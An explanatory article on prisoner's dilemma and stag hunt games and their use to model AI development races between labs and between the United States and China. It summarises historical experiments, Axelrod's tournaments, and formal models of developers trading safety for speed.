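# Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt Models of AI Races and Lab Coordination

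## The two games and where they came from

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In both, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or to defect (go their own way), and both can end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each does better by cooperating if the other cooperates too, but may defect out of doubt that the other will. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the two games to explain why AI companies, or the United States and China, might race towards powerful systems when all of them would be safer going slower. Both games are older than the debate about AI, and most of what is known about them comes from outside it.

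### The prisoner's dilemma

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual values, in that order, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

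| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A should therefore defect either way, which makes defection a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by cooperating.

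Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Trust does not help, because even if A is certain that B will cooperate, A still does best by defecting, for a payoff of 5.

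Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, first tested the game on people in January 1950 to see whether real players would reach the equilibrium. Their subjects were two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, who played a hundred rounds and communicated only through their moves. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) gives the payoffs, which favored Williams. If both men cooperated, Alchian earned half a cent and Williams earned one cent. If both defected, Alchian earned nothing and Williams earned half a cent. Alchian earned one cent by defecting alone and Williams earned two, and in either case the other man lost one cent.

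A hundred rounds of mutual defection would have paid Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would have paid Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. They finished with 40 cents and 65 cents. Given the payoffs, those totals are possible only if the two men cooperated together in exactly 60 rounds and Williams cooperated in ten more rounds than Alchian. Overall, Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. According to a second-hand account by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and the arrangement broke down just before the end.

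One pair of players is not much evidence, but later experimenters have found the same middling level of cooperation many times. Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the equilibrium idea, and *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. John Nash, who had proposed the equilibrium, disagreed. He wrote to them that the hundred rounds were one long game because each player could react to what the other had done before. He described a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever, and noted that two players who both follow it are in equilibrium if the game has no known end. He was also surprised at how much money the two had failed to win, writing that "one would have thought them more rational."

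Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, devised the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both get a token one. Confessing is defection, and each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does. The handout from Tucker's talk does not contain the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", though he usually gets the credit for it. The name first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

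### The stag hunt

Some theorists think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong picture of a cooperation problem. They argue that rational players cannot solve a problem in which cooperating is never an equilibrium, yet people do manage to cooperate. A small change to the payoffs, raising R above T, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which rational players can solve because joining a cooperator now gives a higher payoff than exploiting one.

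The stag hunt gets its name from a passage about early humans in Rousseau's *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). To take a deer, every hunter had to stay faithfully at his post. But if a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it without scruple and "cared very little" that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau's hunter is short-sighted, one of a people who "hardly thought of the morrow", and he leaves without considering what the others might do. In the game theorists' version, the hunter thinks ahead. He likes venison best and knows that the others do too, but he may still go after the hare because he is not sure they will stay at their posts.

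Let a share of the stag be worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting stag alone 0. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so T and P are both 3. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hares gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. Neither hunter gains by switching alone in either case, so the game has two Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag.

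Which choice is better depends on how probable it is that the other hunter will cooperate. Call that probability p. Hunting stag is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and hunting hare is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the required confidence, which with these payoffs is 3 / (1 + 3), or 3/4. A hunter who thinks his partner is 70% likely to hold his post should go after the hare, even though he would rather have the stag and thinks he would probably get it. In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the inequality.

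The three-quarters threshold is demanding. A player with no idea what the other will do might reasonably treat both moves as equally likely, and would then do better hunting hares. Game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium when T + P exceeds R + S, as it does here (6 against 4). Hunting stag is riskier in larger groups. Suppose that six hunters must all hold their posts, and each thinks the other five are each 90% reliable, independently of one another. The chance that all five stay is about 59%, well short of the 75% needed. Each would have to be about 94% reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an investigation that a single leak would ruin, where only "a very trusting fool" would think it rational to cooperate if each participant were as likely to defect as to cooperate.

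### Fear between states

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, applied the stag hunt to the study of war. Jervis (1978) opens *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with it because he wants the case most favourable to peace. Even if every state is content with the status quo and would choose general disarmament over being the only one armed, they may still arm because no authority above them can enforce agreements. One state may think that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot control its impulses, or fears a third state. Voicing this suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have more reason to expect that state to defect.

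In a stag hunt, states that prefer mutual cooperation still defect, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, if they aren't confident enough that others will cooperate. An observer who saw only their arms could not tell which game they were playing. Jervis distinguishes the games by motive. States defect to protect themselves in both, but in the prisoner's dilemma they also defect to take advantage of others.

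Jervis thought the fear depends most on how badly a player does when exploited, which is S in the notation here. The hunting example supports this. If hunting stag alone means starvation, and S falls from 0 to −5, the required confidence rises from 3/4 to 8/9. If the lone hunter has food at home and S is 2, it falls to 1/2. Jervis's own example compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the Channel and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side, so it could not safely wait, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

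States face difficulties that Rousseau's hunters did not. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors. States also seek resources and buffer zones beyond their borders, which alarms the people who live there. The security dilemma itself is that many of the steps that make one state safer make another less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid the coast or cut off the trade of any other maritime country, whatever Britain intended.

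People in such a situation can overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, and both build. He left out the possibility that neither would build, and concluded that Britain should build.

Jervis gives nearly as much weight to the opposite mistake. Statesmen who are too alert to the security dilemma may take an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. He thought the British made this mistake with Hitler, partly because of the lesson they had drawn from the First World War.

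In his account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, which together give four cases. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to defend one's own. The second is whether weapons and postures for attack look different from those for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
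|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, since arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from a rival's. Most of history fits here. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm defensively, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

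Beliefs about these variables matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most European leaders expected a short war in which whoever moved first would win. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, Europe would have been in the doubly stable case, and in a crisis each army would have rushed to its own trenches. He admits that many cases are hard to classify, and that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war.

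### Playing more than once

Rivals usually meet again, which changes the prisoner's dilemma a good deal. Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, also a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The first tournament drew fourteen entries. Each game ran for 200 moves (Tesfatsion, 2003, *Notes on Axelrod’s Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*). The psychologist Anatol Rapoport won with tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move.

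Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament, which received 62 entries from people who knew what had won the first. This time he did not tell them how long the games would be. He drew five lengths at random, ranging from 63 to 308 moves, and used the same five for every pair. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod said it won because it was nice (it never defects first), quick to retaliate, ready to forgive, free of envy and easy to understand.

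With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation with tit for tat is stable when the chance of another round, w, is at least 2/3. Against a player using tit for tat, cooperating throughout earns R every round, for an expected total of R / (1 − w). There are two deviations to check. Defecting for good earns T once and P ever after, which does no better than cooperating if w is at least (T − R) / (T − P), or 2/4. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns T, then S, then T again, and does no better if w is at least (T − R) / (R − S), or 2/3. Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is the higher value. At w = 2/3, steady cooperation and alternation both earn an expected total of 9, and permanent defection earns 7.

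Above the threshold, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Jervis had remarked in general terms. Suppose w = 0.9 and two players each choose between tit for tat and permanent defection. Two tit-for-tat players expect 30 each, and two defectors expect 10 each. If one player chooses each strategy, the defector expects 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. Now R is the best payoff and S the worst, and a player needs only 1 / (16 + 1), or about 6%, confidence that the other will play tit for tat to justify playing it too. As in any stag hunt, though, two players who each expect the other to defect permanently have no reason to switch. Game theorists have proved that the repeated game has equilibria with any level of cooperation, from none to complete.

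Tit for tat's reputation has declined since the 1980s. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the entries' surviving Fortran code running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile, won 31%. The field was friendly, with an average cooperation rate of 75%, and many entrants had designed their programs to work well with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, most of the top places went to programs trained by learning algorithms, and Borufsen's was the highest-ranked original entry, at 16th.

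Mistakes do more damage. If each move has a small chance of coming out as its opposite, one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off alternating reprisals. Over a long enough game, their average payoff falls from 3 a round to 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. With an error rate of 1% in the replayed tournament, overall cooperation dropped from 75% to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. One remedy is generosity, which means letting some defections go unpunished. A formula that Per Molander published in 1985 gives how often a player can do this without inviting exploitation, and with Axelrod's payoffs it is one time in three. Generosity works when errors are rare, but if they are frequent enough, the other side's moves carry hardly any information and defecting is again the best reply.

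So rivals must be able to see what the other has done, as well as expect to meet again. Jervis made the same point about arms control. Inspection helps states that are willing to cooperate if others do. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side can check the other's conduct at every step and loses little if the other cheats.

They must also not know which round is the last. In a known final round there is no future to protect, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In long games with a fixed end, though, real people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, much as Alchian and Williams did. Players can also reason backwards without a fixed end. If both can foresee a stage after which another meeting is too unlikely to make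 up for the gain from defecting, they can expect defection at that stage and work back from there.

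## How competing developers trade safety for speed

In the games described so far, a player can only cooperate or defect, but an AI developer can cut its safety work a little or a lot. How much it cuts depends on how strong it thinks its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. It was published in a journal in 2016, and most later work on AI races refers to it.

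### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

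A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is decisive if µ is 0.5 and minor if µ is 10.

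Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to that team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain from the cut is εes/µ. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses full safety.

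If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap ∆ between the two most capable teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − ∆, and its payoff would also be s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety falls to ∆/e, so the leader chooses that level.

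Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. The last two columns use µ = 2 and e = 1. The formulas are for those values and change form at other values because safety cannot exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Disaster risk | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 1/3 | 0.667 |
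| Every team's capability | ∆ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) | 5/12 | 0.672 |

Racing also lowers the racers' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which at e = 1 is the winner's average safety divided by the number of teams, n. Five teams that know nothing can expect 0.08 each. If all of them took full precautions, they could expect 0.20 each, but then any one of them would gain by cutting its precautions a little. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses a level of safety rather than one of two moves.

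Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk with five teams from 0.60 to 0.20 when no team has any information, and from about 0.67 to about 0.45 in the other two cases.

### Why knowledge raises the risk

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to choose one level of safety for every race it might be in. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, cutting safety never gains a team more than it loses, so both teams stay fully safe. A team that knows only its own capability can tell when it is weak and has little chance of winning without cutting safety. In the same example, it sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is less than one point behind, which happens in three races out of four.

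The difference in risk between public and private knowledge of capabilities is larger when skill matters more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low, so the winner will have taken risks only if every team's capability is low. That becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if a rival is close behind, which is much more common. At µ = 10, with two teams and e still at 1, the risk is 1.3% when capabilities are private and 9.7% when they are public. Private knowledge is sometimes riskier, though. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% with private knowledge and 67% with public knowledge. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%.

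By the same reasoning, extra teams lower the risk when capabilities are private and µ is high, because a larger field makes it less likely that every team is weak. Going from two teams to five at µ = 10 cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. With public capabilities, the same change raises it from 9.7% to 22%, because the two leading teams are likely to be closer in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that the industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when the pool is spread over more firms.

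Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge at high enmity may not carry over to races in which luck plays a part, because in their model the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which a small lead raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. They call a race more decisive if small leads matter more, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In these races, states compete less if they learn that they are far apart and harder if they learn that they are close. They find that public information is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive, and Armstrong and colleagues' contest is as decisive as a race can be.

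### Stopping and slowing down

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that there is exactly one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter. Teams choose once and cannot react to each other. They also have no option to stay out of the race or slow down.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries seeking superintelligence. Each can pause, which is completely safe, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A separate variable measures how much the winner gains over the loser, so losing the race can be less bad than losing control of the AI. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop at any time. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which makes the problem a stag hunt. If firms cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, they end up in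 a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose racing together raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the racing speed. Keeping pace with safety research then lowers annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5% a year.

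Pacing may not be an equilibrium even when both firms would do better by it. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between, as in a stag hunt. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Ignorance of rivals' progress made teams safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team moved only once, but firms that have to respond to each other's moves need to see them.

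### Copying whoever does best

Developers can end up racing without calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, but occasionally try a strategy at random. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances v steps (v > 1). Both earn a little along the way. The first to finish takes a large prize, which they split if they tie, but a developer who has been unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p.

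In a short race, the prize far outweighs all other payoffs, so four numbers are enough to describe the game. They are payoffs per round, which makes a prize won sooner worth more, and they are scaled so that two safe developers get 1 each. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe developer gets roughly 0 and the unsafe one gets 2v(1 − p). Two unsafe developers get v(1 − p) each. In Han and colleagues' main example, v = 1.5.

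| Risk p | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | No dilemma: all prefer to be unsafe |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | Stag hunt, required confidence 82% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt, required confidence 18% |

Han and colleagues divide this range into three zones. Below p = 1 − 1/v, or 0.33 here, unsafe development gives developers a higher collective payoff and also spreads by imitation. They call this the innovation zone and argue that regulation would do harm there. Above p = 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78, safe development spreads without help, so regulation is unnecessary. In the dilemma zone between these thresholds, developers would do better if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. This is the only zone where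 regulation helps. The payoffs make it a prisoner's dilemma up to p = 2/3 and, above that, a stag hunt in which unsafe development is the risk-dominant choice.

Tit for tat did well in Axelrod's tournaments but fails in a short race. By the time a developer using it responds, the unsafe developer is half a step ahead and will win. Extra developers widen the dilemma zone, because one developer that cuts corners can beat all the safe ones. In a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and safety usually spreads without intervention. Han and colleagues find that developers in some long races are too cautious for their own good, and recommend encouraging risk in those races.

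That advice should be applied with care because welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race. A race in the "innovation zone" could therefore still be bad for the public. The model also relies on imitation, which requires many comparable developers with visible results. The few companies at the frontier of AI have not run this race before, so they have no winners to copy.

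A regulator has to know the risk before it can tell which zone a race is in. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) tested letting safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival (a sanction) or speed up a safe one (a reward). Sanctions reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone even when they were inefficient. But sanctions that slowed the rival a lot and the sanctioning developer only a little also suppressed risk-taking in the innovation zone. Rewards did not have this side effect, but they were usually weaker. Developers who gave rewards remained rare, because others took the help without returning it. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

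A voluntary pledge removes the need to know how risky the race is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can promise before the race to be safe, and allows sanctions only against those who break the promise. At low risk, developers who refused the pledge and raced openly did best. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers took the pledge, punished those who broke it and raced against anyone who refused it, so refusing gained a developer nothing. At high risk, most developers were safe without a pledge. The scheme depends on catching and penalising cheats, and when punishment was inefficient, some developers took the pledge and broke it.

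### When safety research makes racing faster

A technical advance in safety does not always make a race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, has developers divide their resources, such as computing power, between safety and performance. Their formula for safety is

safety = A × (safety spending)^α ÷ (performance)^θ.

A is the productivity of safety research. When θ is above 0, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and this added difficulty is called a safety tax. Suppose θ is 1 and a breakthrough doubles A. If developers then double performance, the added difficulty cancels the gain from the breakthrough, and safety returns to its original level.

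The same formula shows why making computing power more expensive could raise or lower safety. Suppose performance grows with spending to the power β, and a price rise halves what a developer can buy for both safety and performance. With α = ½, β = 1 and θ = 1, performance falls by half and safety rises by 41%. With α = 1 and β = ½ instead, safety falls by 29%. The price rise improves safety only if the drop in performance raises safety by more than buying less for safety lowers it. This calculation assumes that developers divide their spending the same way after the price rise, but real developers would probably change the split.

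Fudenberg and Koh's model gives somewhat more reason for hope about safety research, because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But racing is still an equilibrium when the risk is low enough, even if safety research moves almost as fast as full-speed AI development.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned how to make it safe. A state that is behind may cut corners to get ahead if it is capable and the rivals are very hostile to each other. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up.

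### People and language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the evolutionary model with human players. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Players competed in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had ever chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

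An average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe tie, so each gets half the prize (50 points) plus one point a round, for a total of 59. Two who always choose Unsafe also split the prize and get two points a round, but each loses everything with probability p, so each expects (1 − p)(50 + 18), or 68(1 − p). Safety is therefore better for both only if p exceeds about 13%. The group with a 10% maximum risk was not in a social dilemma, since two unsafe players could expect 61.2 each.

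If players had to choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between 13% and about 51%, and a stag hunt from there to about 92%. In the stag hunt, a player would need to be 68% confident that the rival will play Safe for Safe to be the better choice at a maximum risk of 60%, but 3% confident at 90%. Real players could mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which makes steady safety harder to sustain. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who makes one Unsafe move against an always-safe rival wins the prize with a 10% risk of setback, for an expected payoff of about 99.

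Raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to people's choices. After the first round, the 60% and 90% groups both chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered predictions that both factors would matter.

The clearest other pattern was retaliation. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was reversed. Players who were behind may also have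 chosen Unsafe for a reason other than fear of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe payoff at no risk.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race in August with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in place of people. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the Gemini models. The human average was 56%. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven patterns, and people used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

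Pham and colleagues also compared a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model. At its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Qwen showed no such drop, and it never chose Unsafe at any of the three risk levels when the game was presented as a story about technology. People in the earlier experiment didn't show the drop either, and still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90% risk.

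A model can choose a sensible-looking move without following the game. The researchers tested whether Qwen could follow it, and found that Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. This does not show that the other seven models had as much trouble, but it is a reason not to interpret a low Unsafe rate as caution. Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to gamble, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

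## Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

An AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how dangerous the race is and how much winning is worth. People who argue about the United States and China often assume that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that both slow down but must race whatever the other does.

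*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026) quotes two people who make this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do, seemed fanciful. He thought that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 social media post, contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can deter an attack with warheads it never fires. But if building AGI and using it are the same act, a country that doesn't build it has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

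The two games differ in whether a country would still race if it knew its rival had stopped, and arguments for racing often leave this open. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That could be true in either game. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports a more conditional argument, that Washington can be cautious if it has an enforceable, verifiable treaty with China or can disrupt China's AI development. Someone who would accept the treaty wants assurance that China will also hold back, as a player in a stag hunt would.

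Racing does not by itself show which game the two countries are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when going fast is not clearly in their own interest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring decisive military power. They argue that a race for such power would also raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt.

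### One prize and one shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, analyzes the dispute using a model with four parameters. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

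Before counting c, a country that accelerates alone gains

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g exceeds c and a stag hunt if c exceeds g. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then g is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt |

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate the required confidence, but it follows from these payoffs. P − S is always g and R − T is c − g, so the formula for a stag hunt gives g / (c − g + g), or g/c. When c is 25, this is 16/25, so a country should hold back only if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will. The threshold falls to 50% when c reaches 32. When c is between 16 and 32, both countries would be happy to go slowly together, but a country with no idea what its rival will do should accelerate.

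Abraham and colleagues assume that the full cost occurs if either country accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. Slowing down therefore cannot make a country safer when its rival is accelerating. If the cost instead occurs only when an accelerating country wins, the required confidence at c = 25 rises to 85%, because a country that accelerates alone might escape the cost. But above a cost of about 53, going slowly is better even against an accelerating rival, because the careful country might win and both would then avoid the cost.

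### A race that can end in any round

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, which ends the game. AGI arrives in each round with probability 1 − p. Until then, each round yields an interim return from ordinary AI progress. The countries can agree to keep to the baseline pace, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates.

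In Axelrod's tournaments, a player could retaliate against any defection except at the very end. In an AI race, a country that cheats may win before its rival can retaliate. If the returns before AGI arrives are the same at either pace, the condition for the threat of retaliation to work simplifies to c > (1 − p)g. The cheating country has an edge only if AGI arrives in the round when it alone is accelerating. After that, its rival accelerates too, the odds are even again, and both countries will incur the loss c whenever AGI arrives.

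Take g = 16 and c = 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose only once. The threat deters cheating as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month and detection takes a month, the agreement is safe. If detection takes two years, the chance that AGI arrives first is 71%, and a country gains by cheating.

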